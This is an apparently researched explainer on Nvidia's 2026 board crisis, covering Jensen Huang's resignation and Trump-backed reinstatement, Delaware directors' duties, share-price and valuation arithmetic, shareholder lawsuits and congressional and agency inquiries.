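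Trump's account is vaguer. *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026) reports that he told CNBC he had dialled into a board meeting. But *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Gioino, 2026) notes that he said only that he was "represented" there, not whether he dialled in himself. He also said he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them", and a White House spokesman called him "totally involved". NBC News reported that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials also pressed the board, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Trump clearly intervened, but it is uncertain how directly he was involved in the meeting that decided the matter.

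The directors voted on Sunday evening, and Nvidia announced the result on Monday before the market opened. Moments before the announcement, Trump told Liz Landers, a PBS NewsHour reporter, by phone that Huang was "back where he should be". When she asked what he meant, he replied, "Yep, well, he will be soon hopefully." The directors had voted hours earlier, so someone had probably told Trump the outcome before Nvidia told its shareholders.

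Trump himself owns Nvidia shares. Gioino reports that they were among his three biggest individual investments at the end of 2025, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million, and that his latest disclosure shows purchases of up to $380,000 more in the weeks before the scandal. The White House says outside advisers run his portfolio without direction from him, and nothing in the disclosures contradicts this. Richard Painter, who was George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, was worried that a president may favour policies that raise the value of what he owns, a problem the advisers can't fix. The federal conflict-of-interest rules do not formally bind presidents.

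### What the board and the president vouched for

Nvidia gave two grounds for reinstating Huang. After "a series of discussions and meetings" with him, the board was "satisfied" about his candour and his ability to lead. Based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", it was also confident that his return posed "no national security risk".

The first ground shows that the directors questioned Huang and believed him, but not what he told them. They may have concluded that he had disclosed everything, or that his earlier silence was forgivable. Inquisitr reports that Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December that he had had affairs with a senior Nvidia employee and with Alice Huang. By that account, he had stopped hiding them by then. But Nvidia cited only Huang's own word as evidence of his honesty. It did not mention even a preliminary report from Joon Kim, the lawyer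 whom the independent directors had hired to investigate.

On security, the board relayed the opinion of officials it did not name. It did not say which agencies they spoke for or whether they had put anything in writing. In a post welcoming the decision, Trump wrote that, according to the attorney general, there was no evidence of unlawful conduct on Huang's part and his return would not endanger national security. He told CNBC that officials "did a study" and felt that Huang was "exonerated", then added, "I don't know what word you want to use", according to the transcript in ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

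"No evidence of unlawful conduct" means that, by that weekend, the government knew of nothing showing that Huang had committed a crime. Exonerating him would have required a thorough investigation that cleared him. Ten days earlier, the Justice Department had still not reached a conclusion about Alice Huang, and *Harvard Law professor* (Fried, 2026) notes that the department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. That investigation could easily produce evidence about how Nvidia's side handled the sales. The public has only Trump's summary of the attorney general's view.

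The assurance was also about Huang personally. In the same post, Trump told Nvidia to keep investigating its compliance with export controls. When CNBC's Eamon Javers asked him about those controls, Trump said that customers reselling chips was "a problem that they may have into the future".

A foreign intelligence service can target someone who has committed no crime, and may well prefer to. So on the security question, the directors had only the assurance they had asked for, which Trump says he gave "with everything we know". He didn't dispute that Alice Huang had been in touch with China's Ministry of State Security. "Well, who isn't in contact?" he said, adding that losing Jensen Huang would be "a far bigger threat", which is a reason to accept the risk but doesn't show that there is none.

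The intelligence agencies partly supported him, since their briefers did not believe she had passed on anything significant, but they still disagreed about what the intelligence showed. Trump had no such reservations, and by 27 November he was saying that he had "a lot of information" and that Huang was "absolutely fine", according to *Trump doubles down on support for Nvidia CEO amid national security concerns* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

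### The terms

Huang immediately regained his posts as president, chief executive and director, and Colette Kress went back to being only chief financial officer. Jones, who had expressed full confidence in Kress eleven days earlier, now expressed "every confidence in Jensen". Jones stayed as chair, so Huang now works under a separate chair for the first time.

Nvidia said that the independent committee's investigation "will proceed to conclusion" and that Huang would cooperate with it. The new committee on national security and export controls was hiring specialist lawyers. The company also began looking for its first chief compliance officer, who will report to the board's nominating and governance committee. That reporting line is probably the most useful of the terms, because a compliance chief who answered to Huang would have found it hard to question one of his customers or friendships.

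Nvidia announced no conditions on Huang. It did not cut his pay, reprimand him, put him on probation or limit his dealings with customers, and it did not say that his job depended on what the investigators found. As it had on 8 November, it said the inquiry was about his being "the target of a foreign intelligence effort", and it did not mention the relationships with employees. The directors may have agreed to private conditions, but shareholders can't hold them to those.

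### What directors owe shareholders

Nvidia is a Delaware company (Nvidia, *Form 10-K*, 2026), so Delaware law defines its directors' duties. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law, quoted in Kahl's *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (2026), puts a company's affairs under the direction of its board. Presidents have no role in this, and shareholders have only an indirect one, since they can elect different directors but can't order the current ones to rehire somebody.

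The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves or an outsider. If they do both, courts apply the "business judgment rule" and do not ask whether the decision was wise.

A claim that the directors were careless would be hard to win. In the best-known case, from 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for approving the company's sale after a meeting of about two hours, with little idea of what the company was worth. Nvidia's directors did more than that, and most large companies now shield their directors from damages for carelessness. The directors' defense is weakest on the government's input. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts only if the company chose those experts with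 reasonable care, and Nvidia did not choose the president.

The duty of loyalty is harder to assess. A director can vote the way a president wants without breaching it, since the president's goodwill is worth a lot to a company that needs export licences. But a director who voted that way to keep himself out of an investigation may have breached it.

The law neither required the board to rehire Huang nor forbade it. Delaware's courts expect directors to work for the shareholders' benefit but let them choose how far ahead to look. Directors also may not knowingly let a company break the law because it is profitable. People on both sides of the argument nevertheless speak as if the law required directors to maximise the share price. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*, is more careful and says that if boosting the price is the board's whole duty,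 it did the right thing, at least in the short term.

### The case for the board

Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks the affairs were not the real reason Huang left. He argues that no sensible board would destroy $1 trillion of value because a chief executive had consensual affairs and tried to hide them. He thinks the directors feared that Washington would pursue the company, and possibly the directors themselves, for damaging national security. Trump then removed that fear, and the directors changed their minds in response to the new facts. Shareholders gained enormously on the day, so Fried calls the rehiring one of the best governance decisions ever, "even if the board buckled under pressure".

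He also argues that company policies such as the code of conduct exist to protect stockholders, so it makes no sense to enforce them in a way that ruins stockholders. He expects the investigation to end in a pay cut and a reprimand. He tells people worried about government meddling that there were two interventions, and he blames a leak from the Trump administration for starting the crisis.

Fried's evidence that the directors were afraid is that they promptly reversed their decision once Trump had reassured them. But they would also have done so if they were giving in to Trump, or if they were panicking about the share price and wanted an excuse to reinstate Huang. The earlier events don't fit Fried's theory well. The directors stood by Huang after the spying reports and let him go only when the press reported a relationship with a subordinate. Trump had also reportedly urged Huang to stay,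 which he would be unlikely to do if he were about to punish Nvidia for keeping him.

The theory may not help the directors much. If they feared for themselves, they had a personal stake in both letting Huang go and taking him back, and courts defer less to directors with a personal stake. Fried's view of the code is also too narrow. A rule about relationships with subordinates protects the subordinates as well as the shareholders, and other employees will judge for themselves whether it applies to the boss.

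Other defenders mostly said the board had no alternative. Jeff Christian, who runs the executive search firm Christian & Timbers, told Forlini and Kahn that Huang's absence was doing more damage than his return would. Dan Ives, the analyst who on 15 November had seen "no chance" of a comeback, now said the board "had no choice", according to Nolan. Linda Ford of the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland was more sympathetic than approving. She thought the episode showed how hard it is for a board to hold its position when a company is built around one person, but said shareholders would want to know what had changed.

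Kahl accepts that the directors had no choice but blames them for that, because they had failed to give investors a credible alternative. This seems right, since much of what shareholders gained from Huang's return was relief from a danger the board had created by never preparing a successor. Reinstating him may still have been the best decision available that Sunday, and the board can deserve some credit for it while deserving most of the blame for the position it was in.

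### The case that it gave way

Charles Elson, a governance specialist formerly at the University of Delaware, told Bomey that the reversal showed "a total lack of backbone". Because Huang had hidden an affair from the board, Elson also questioned how the directors could rely on what he told them in future. Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, asked what constraints they could now put on Huang. "Just because Jensen Huang is indispensable doesn't mean he should be unaccountable," he said.

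Jaworski's question is hard for the board because its main power over a chief executive is to dismiss him, and it has just shown that it is unwilling to do so. Huang and everyone who works for him know this. Bloomberg reported that the directors didn't consult senior managers, who found out only at the last minute. Those managers would have been best placed to say how staff would react.

Several critics focused on Trump. Peter Cohan of Babson College said the board should have listened to the president's request and then kept looking for a new chief executive. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins Carey Business School called it "crazy" to bow to pressure on behalf of someone who had hurt the company's reputation, and thought shareholders should demand a new board. Both spoke to the Associated Press for *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). In the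 same article, Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School said an independent director should serve no more than eight years; Jones has served for 33.

Trump gave these critics some of their best evidence. He told CNBC that "some other board would have fought it" and that a fight would have been a disaster. He also said that the board had forced Huang out, which contradicts Jones's claim that Huang resigned voluntarily.

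Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management told CNBC that the whole board should resign. In the article he wrote with Henriques and Tian, he compared the case with earlier ones. They argue that founders sometimes earn a second chance, but that departures over misconduct or dishonesty are normally final.

| Executive | Why he left | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs, Apple | Lost a power struggle, 1985 | Returned after 12 years |
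| Harry Stonecipher, Boeing | Affair that broke the code of conduct, 2005 | Did not return |
| Mark Hurd, HP | Expense reports that concealed a relationship with a contractor, 2010 | Did not return |
| Steve Easterbrook, McDonald's | Relationship with an employee, 2019 | Did not return |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Not "consistently candid" with the board, 2023 | Returned within days; most of the board left |
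| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Personal conduct and "lack of candor", 2026 | Returned after 11 days; same board |

Stonecipher, Hurd and Easterbrook were hired managers whom their companies could replace, so the table may reflect how dispensable they were more than how boards view dishonesty. Altman's case is the closest parallel, because OpenAI's directors also complained about candour, had no settled successor and came under overwhelming pressure. But most of the directors who had lost confidence in Altman then left, whereas Nvidia's directors have to supervise a man whose honesty they publicly doubted and then vouched for five days later.

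In late November, S&P Global Ratings, which assesses how likely companies are to repay their debts, put Nvidia on watch for a possible downgrade. According to Inquisitr, the agency said Huang's departure and return had exposed weaknesses in management and in the board's oversight.

It is hard to tell whether the directors reinstated Huang because of pressure from Trump or because of the falling share price. Between their refusal on Tuesday 17 November and their vote on Sunday, the shares fell, Trump began to push for Huang's return, and the directors talked to Huang and got their assurance on security. Asked whether the falling market had affected his own thinking, Trump said, "Probably so." The assurance seems the least likely cause, because a board that asks the government whether a man is safe to rehire has usually already begun to consider rehiring him. The directors could also have asked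 for one before they refused Huang, and no public evidence suggests that the agencies learned anything that week to clear him.

### Deciding before the inquiry reported

Kim had been at work for less than two weeks when the directors voted. They had a decent reason not to wait for him. Such an investigation can take months, and in the meantime an interim chief would have run Nvidia while a search firm looked for someone to fill a job that Huang publicly wanted back. The directors also kept the power to act on whatever Kim finds.

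Huang's return helps the investigators in one way, because the company can now order him to answer questions and dismiss him if he refuses. After he resigned, they had to rely on his promise to cooperate.

In other ways the reinstatement makes the investigators' work harder. Kim's team must now ask employees about a man who has power over their careers again, and some will be more careful about what they say. The investigators also know which answer would be convenient. The board has vouched for Huang twice, on 8 November before it had hired anyone to investigate and on 23 November before it had heard the result. If Kim reports something serious, the directors will have to admit a second large mistake and remove a chief executive whom the president calls a national treasure. They have also seen what happened to the shares last time. Fried confidently forecast a pay cut and a reprimand before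 there were any findings, which indicates how far the decision has already narrowed the likely outcomes.

McDonald's dismissed Easterbrook in 2019 after a brief inquiry into one relationship and let him keep a severance package worth tens of millions of dollars. The next year it found evidence of relationships with three more employees, sued him for lying, and eventually recovered about $105 million. Nvidia's directors had more warning than McDonald's board about the risk of settling early, because a second relationship had already surprised them.

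They could have made Huang interim chief executive until Kim reported, or said publicly that his appointment depended on the findings. Either would probably have pleased investors nearly as much, and would have given the investigators' conclusions some influence over whether he stayed. Critics who thought he should never return would still have been dissatisfied.

### The inquiry since his return

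By 5 December the committee had published no findings about Huang. Nvidia was still investigating whether his relationship with Alice Huang had broken US law or company policy, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"* (2026). Press coverage that week mentioned no changes to the board.

The inquiry had grown, however. On 4 December Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that it could not file its detailed quarterly report on time, and described what the investigators were examining. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, calls this the fullest account of the investigation so far. It now covers:

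- Huang's relationship with Alice Huang
- his relationships with Nvidia employees
- a relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide field operations, and a former sales leader at the server maker Supermicro, whom he reportedly married in March
- possible breaches of export controls

That is much wider than the "foreign intelligence effort" of the board's first statement, and much closer to what private lawyers can find out. Supermicro buys Nvidia's chips and builds them into servers, so Puri's case raises the same question as Huang's, whether a senior person's private life affected how Nvidia treated a customer. Prosecutors have charged a Supermicro co-founder with diverting servers to China, but nothing in Nvidia's notice connects Puri's relationship with that case. The company is also re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan.

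In the notice, Nvidia said that it had a "material weakness" in its internal controls, meaning that the procedures for keeping its accounts accurate were flawed enough to let a significant error through. It said the weakness arose because senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported their relationships as company policy requires. Nvidia said that it had found no significant errors in the statements it had already published.

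A hidden affair bears on accounting because financial controls depend on senior people declaring their conflicts of interest, so that somebody else can check the deals they are involved in. If an auditor learns that they did not, it has to wonder what else they left out. On 3 December, after discussions with the board's audit committee, Nvidia concluded that investors should no longer rely on management's favourable assessment of its financial controls in the last annual report, or on the matching report by its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. It also withdrew its conclusions about its disclosure procedures in the annual report and two later quarterly reports. All of these reports date from Huang's first spell as chief executive.

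Nvidia, not Kim, reached this conclusion, and "senior management" does not identify anyone. But Huang and Puri are the only senior managers whose relationships the company has said it is investigating, so it is hard to read the sentence as excluding Huang. Eleven days after the board said it was satisfied with his candour, Nvidia told its regulator that senior management's failure to disclose had undermined its controls. Both statements can be true if the directors meant only that he was now being honest with them.

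The problem seems to have become urgent quickly. On 1 December Kress told a UBS conference that she still expected to file on time, but three days later she signed the notice that Nvidia could not do so. The company expected to file by 9 December, within the extension the rules allow. As chief executive again, Huang will have to certify the report personally, including its disclosures about the company's controls.

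## The share price, the quarterly results and what investors inferred

Nvidia's share price was already falling when the scandal began. It closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October, according to the Dow Jones data in Morningstar's *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026). By 30 October, the day after The New York Times first reported the suspicions about Alice Huang, it had dropped 14.5%.

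The market values below are estimates. NVIDIA reported a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion, or $2.70 a share, which implies about 24.2 billion shares. Each value is that share count multiplied by the closing price.

| Date | Why it matters | Close | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record close | $239.24 | $5.79 trillion |
| 30 October | Day after the first spying report | about $204.63 | $4.95 trillion |
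| 3 November | Midterm elections | $206.69 | $5.00 trillion |
| 5 November | Largest one-day fall before the resignation | $181.60 | $4.39 trillion |
| 6 November | Last close before the board's inquiry | $186.64 | $4.52 trillion |
| 11 November | Last close before the resignation | $173.73 | $4.20 trillion |
| 12 November | Resignation | $166.19 | $4.02 trillion |
| 13 November | Last close before the new chip rule | $162.85 | $3.94 trillion |
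| 19 November | Two days after the results | $145.98 | $3.53 trillion |
| 20 November | Last close before the reinstatement | $125.53 | $3.04 trillion |
| 23 November | Reinstatement | $165.05 | $3.99 trillion |

The shares fell again after Nvidia delayed its detailed quarterly report on 4 December. Inquisitr put the drop at 7.8%, a loss of roughly $310 billion if the company was still worth about $4 trillion.

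The first spying report seems to have done little lasting damage to the share price. The shares closed at $206.69 on 3 November, slightly above their level the day after the report (Lincoln, 2026, *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Shares Climb 2.3%*). On 5 November they fell 9%, which wiped out about $450 billion, although nobody had yet reported that the relationship was romantic. Reuters's report that day that Beijing was holding Nvidia chips in Hong Kong might have contributed, as might the recent midterm victory of the Democrats, many of whom want to slow the building of data centres. The shares rose 2.8% on 6 November (Rich, 2026, *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Shares Up 2.8%*), when the Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang, though the report may have come too late in the day to affect trading.

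### Figures that don't seem to agree

On the morning of 12 November Stanciuc wrote that Nvidia had lost roughly $600 billion since the board announced its inquiry, and that the shares had fallen by as much as 10% more on news of the resignation. The $600 billion figure looks too high. Between the last close before the inquiry and the close on 11 November, the share price fell by $12.91, which reduced Nvidia's market value by about $310 billion. The loss reaches $600 billion only if the count starts on 4 November, before the 9% fall, or includes trading after the market closed on 11 November.

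Morningstar's tally of rises and falls implies that 11 November was the only day that week Nvidia did not close lower, even though newspapers were reporting that the board might remove Huang. Investors who sold on that news probably did so mostly in the evening, after the market closed, which may explain the closing price.

The 10% fall was also in premarket trading, since Stanciuc's article came out 20 minutes before the New York market opened. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026) reports that the shares then fell as low as $148.80, which was 14.3% below the previous close. They recovered during the day and closed down only 4.3%, a loss of about $180 billion in market value.

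Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026) reported that the shares rose 33% at the opening bell on 23 November, but it gave no opening price, and Inquisitr uses AI tools to produce its articles. The figure is plausible because it implies a price of about $167, close to the $166.60 that Singh's *Jensen Huang is Back. Nvidia Gained $1 Trillion* (2026) recorded at 12.34 p.m. The closing rise of 31.48% is much better supported. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) gives that percentage, and it matches the closing price implied by Phillips's *Jensen Huang Is Back and Nvidia Just Soared 31%* (2026), which valued 2,000 shares at $330,100.

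Some people also said that Nvidia had gained $1.1 trillion that day. 24/7 Wall St. took this figure from a social media post at 10.32 a.m. for its article *Nvidia adds $1.1 trillion in a single session, a stock market first* (2026). The figure was about right at the day's high of $171.50, reported in Mawson's *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket* (2026). By the close the gain was about $956 billion, still the largest one-day increase in any company's value. Even so, the shares closed 5% below their price before the resignation and 31% below their record.

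### The results of 17 November

Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to a record $115.8 billion. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that, up 110%. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud and internet companies. The other $47.5 billion, almost triple the amount a year earlier, came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses.

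China contributed only about 2% of revenue, and the company's forecast for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre processors there.

That forecast was for revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Antonio Di Giacomo, an analyst at the broker XS.com, told Mawson that the results and the outlook beat expectations.

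An investor who worked out the weekly figures in Nvidia's forecast on the evening of 17 November had a reason to sell that was unrelated to Huang. The forecast is less impressive than it looks because the next quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Weekly revenue would rise 4%, from about $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, after growing 20% the quarter before. Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72%. With operating expenses of about $11 billion, weekly operating profit would fall from $5.96 billion to roughly $5.85 billion. Companies tend to issue forecasts they expect to beat, so the quarter may turn out better.

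Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies had grown from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. They show how much demand the company expected, but it might have to pay for the supplies even if that demand didn't come.

Management said little about the scandal beyond Jones's statement ruling out Huang's return. In the written announcement, Colette Kress called Nvidia "an exceptional technology leader, powered by the relentless innovation of our people", which reads a little like a response to those who credited Huang with the company's success.

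The shares fell another 10% between 13 and 19 November, then 14% on 20 November. Reed (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Price Chart Shows 14% Drop in Friday Sell-Off*, describes a wider sell-off in AI shares that day.

### What was Huang worth to investors?

Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, reads the rally of 23 November as the market's valuation of one man. It is a better day to use than the resignation, because the results and the new chip rule were already public by then and the main news about Nvidia was that Huang was back. A rough estimate goes like this:

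1. The shares gained $39.52, which is about $956 billion for the whole company.
2. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.73%. Nvidia makes up about 7% of it, according to Barrett (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, so Nvidia's own jump accounts for about 2.2 points of that. The other companies in the index rose by about 2.7% on average.
3. Nvidia's shares usually move more than the market. If they would have risen twice as much as the others without Huang, that is 5.4%, or about $165 billion.
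4. That leaves about $790 billion, or 26% of what Nvidia was worth on Friday.

The third step is the least reliable. Singh points out that technology shares were already recovering before the market opened and before Nvidia announced Huang's return. Investors had sold AI shares much more heavily than others the week before, so they had more to regain. The chipmakers Micron, Marvell, Intel and AMD rose by an average of about 15% on the day. If Nvidia would have risen by that much anyway, the gain attributable to Huang falls to around $500 billion. But those companies rose partly because of Huang, so this estimate is too low.

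Fear of new export rules also distorts the estimate. Huang returned with the president's public support and a government assurance that he posed no security risk. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026) reports that some investors thought this might remove some of Nvidia's regulatory trouble. Part of the $790 billion therefore probably reflected good relations with Washington, which another chief executive with Trump's support might also have brought.

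Another error makes the estimate of Huang's value too low. Some investors must already have thought on Friday that he might return, since he had offered to and Trump had said he "would not mind". If they put the chance at 20%, Friday's price already included a fifth of his value, and his full value would be nearly $1 trillion.

If investors thought Huang was worth $790 billion, Nvidia's market value should have fallen by about that much when he resigned, but it fell by only $180 billion on 12 November. Some investors had expected him to leave, and others may have hoped for a strong successor or a quick return. Still, nothing that happened in the next eleven days should have led them to value him four times as highly.

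Nvidia lost $1.17 trillion between 11 and 20 November, but that fall also reflects the results, the chip rule and a general rout, so it does not isolate the effect of the resignation either. According to Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026), the market made up half of the previous week's losses on 23 November, which implies that the S&P 500 had lost between 8% and 9% in a week.

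About $500 billion seems a fair guess, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. That would be almost two years of Nvidia's profits at the current rate, which is a lot for one person but only half the figure in the headlines.

The guess has some support from the stockbroker Oppenheimer. Singh reports that its analysts downgraded Nvidia after Huang resigned, though they still thought the business was fundamentally strong, and upgraded it again on 23 November. Both times they told clients that Huang was the reason.

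It is less clear what investors thought Huang would do for profits. Charu Chanana, a strategist at the investment platform Saxo, told Mawson that his return might not justify raising earnings forecasts but made cuts to them less likely. At their lowest close, Nvidia's shares cost less than 12 times the company's annual profit, calculated from the latest quarter. Investors rarely pay so little for a company that expects to grow by 75% unless they doubt it will. Their main fear seems to have been that spending on AI would dry up, and they saw Huang as someone who could keep it going.

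### Suppliers, rivals and the rest of the market

That would explain why so many other companies' shares rose with Nvidia's. Xinhua reported these changes for 23 November:

| Company | Connection with Nvidia | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out Nvidia's chips | +22.3% |
| Dell | Builds servers around them | more than +20% |
| Micron | Makes memory for AI chips | about +19% |
| Marvell | Makes networking parts, and helps cloud companies design their own chips | +18.4% |
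| Intel | Competes in processors, but Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest $5 billion in it | +16.3% |
| Oracle | Buys Nvidia's chips for its data centres | +12.3% |
| AMD | Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs | +6.9% |

On the whole, the companies that depend on Nvidia gained most and its closest rival, AMD, gained least. CoreWeave fits this pattern especially well, because investors had worried that Kress would cut back Nvidia's financing of such customers. Chanana called Huang "arguably the biggest salesman for the entire AI ecosystem". Marvell fits less well, because its work for cloud companies helps them do without Nvidia. AMD may have gained little because investors had expected it to win customers from a weakened Nvidia, or only because it had fallen less the week before.

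Nvidia's share price also affected people who had never chosen to buy the stock, because it is a large part of the index funds in many American pensions. The rally lifted the S&P 500 out of a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Soars 1,471 Points as Huang Returns to Nvidia*.

Investors disagreed about whether the recovery would last. Nigel Green, head of the financial advice firm deVere Group, told Mawson that Nvidia's value could double. James St. Aubin of Ocean Park Asset Management thought more selling might follow. "Jensen's return doesn't answer the big questions investors were grappling with," he told AsiaOne. He meant investors' doubts, which predated the scandal, about whether data centres would earn back their cost.

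Phillips found only six earlier days since 2007 on which an American company worth at least $500 billion had gained 20% or more. A week later, five of the six shares were lower, and the median change across all six was a 3% fall. Five were higher after a year, the exception being Oracle, which rose 36% in September 2025 and had lost more than half its value a year later. The sample is very small, and all six cases come from an AI boom that lifted most large technology companies. Five of the jumps followed company results and the other followed a pause in tariffs, so none is much like the return of a chief executive.

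### Huang's stake and the lawsuits

Huang owns about 3.6% of Nvidia, or roughly 870 million shares. They were worth about $208 billion at the October record, $109 billion on 20 November and $144 billion after his reinstatement. His stake gained about $34 billion on the day he came back. He gains or loses more than $1 billion whenever the shares move by 1%, so he would hardly notice the pay cut that Fried expects.

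An investor filed the first shareholder lawsuit on 9 November, the day after Huang admitted infidelity. The proposed class action, brought on behalf of all investors in the same position, claimed that Nvidia and Huang had misled shareholders about national security concerns and the risk to the company's reputation, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy*. Associated Press' *Nvidia and Jensen Huang face shareholder lawsuit alleging investors were misled* (2026) reports that the complaint focused on how Nvidia and Huang had responded to press reports about the affair.

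The claims soon grew to include allegedly misleading statements about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, according to Levine's *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)* (2026). The proposed class action would cover anyone who bought Nvidia's securities between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026. No court had certified the class by mid-November. Investors who want to lead the case have until 8 January 2027 to apply, according to *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Securities Class Action* (2026), a page the law firm Hagens Berman uses to find clients.

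To win, the investors must show that Nvidia or Huang made a false statement about something important, knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They have good evidence of a false statement. Huang called the relationship "completely normal" shortly before he confessed to it, and Nvidia has since told its regulator that senior managers failed to report relationships as its policy requires. Nvidia would also find it hard to argue that Huang's private life didn't matter to investors, because the shares moved so much when he left and returned.

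The losses are harder to prove, partly because the shares had fallen so far for other reasons. The rebound also reduces what investors can claim, because American law generally limits damages to the difference between what an investor paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth came out. Someone who bought at $186.64 on 6 November could claim at most about $61 a share if that average were $125.53, but only about $22 if it were $165.05.

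Another investor has sued Nvidia's directors and senior executives in a federal court in California. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* reports that the suit accuses them of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags about the alleged affair. An obvious defence would be that they scheduled the sales months in advance, as executives at large companies often do. Much will depend on who knew about the alleged relationship when they sold, and the investor will probably cite Bloomberg's report that people inside Nvidia were asking Huang about infidelity by late 2025.

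## Investigations by Congress, US agencies and Singapore

Congress, federal prosecutors and the Singapore police were all looking into parts of the affair before Jensen Huang resigned. They don't have to wait for a judge to let a lawsuit go ahead before demanding Nvidia's internal documents, as investors who sue the company usually do.

| Inquiry | Main question | Powers | State in early December | Confirmed? |
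|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | What risks did Huang's dealings with Alice Huang and Megaspeed create? | Subpoenas, but no power to charge anyone | Two committees have questioned Huang; Foreign Affairs has questioned Nvidia's top lawyer | Yes |
| Senate Banking Committee | Do the export controls work, and did officials enforce them? | The same | Huang has testified; the commerce secretary is due on 17 December | Yes |
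| Commerce Department | Did Megaspeed break the export rules? | Record demands, inspections, fines, blacklisting | Megaspeed blacklisted | Yes, but a pause is only reported |
| Justice Department | Did Megaspeed commit crimes? | Grand jury, search warrants, prosecution | Open | Yes |
| Counterintelligence | Did Alice Huang work for China? | Surveillance, interviews | Unknown | Surveillance only reported |
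| Singapore police and customs | Did companies lie about servers they bought? | Arrest, search, prosecution | Open against Megaspeed and six people | Yes |

### The House committees

On 5 November, a week after the first spying report, the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked Huang to brief them in private on 18 November. They were John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence. The Select Committee's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026) calls Alice Huang "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset", attributing the claim to the press.

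Huang had until 11 November to reply to the chairmen's first letter. They wrote again on 12 November, the day Nvidia announced his resignation. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), they also wrote to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. Five days later, Huang and Teter agreed to give transcribed interviews.

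In a transcribed interview, committee members and their lawyers question a witness in private while a stenographer records every word. Witnesses usually come voluntarily and often take no oath, though Huang took one. Lying to Congress is a crime with or without an oath. If a witness defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold that person in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

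The committees continued their investigations after the board reinstated Huang. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill* (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026) quotes an Intelligence Committee spokesperson as saying that the decision "changes nothing". Several Republican senators also objected. John Curtis asked what had changed in a week, and Kevin Cramer thought the risk of extortion was reason enough not to rehire Huang. John Cornyn asked what the assurance of "no national security risk" was based on. Cornyn had already lost his seat to a primary opponent whom Trump endorsed, so he risked little by criticising the president. The Associated Press' *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (2026) notes that Republican leaders mostly kept quiet.

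On 1 December the Foreign Affairs and China committees questioned Huang for more than 11 hours. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had run on it or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Bower's *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (2026) reports that he said "I do not recall" 138 times by the chairmen's count.

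Lawyers tell witnesses under oath not to guess, and a chief executive may never have learned the details of one customer's account. But Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, and Nvidia's general counsel says Huang met one of its lawyers in 2025 to discuss an investigation.

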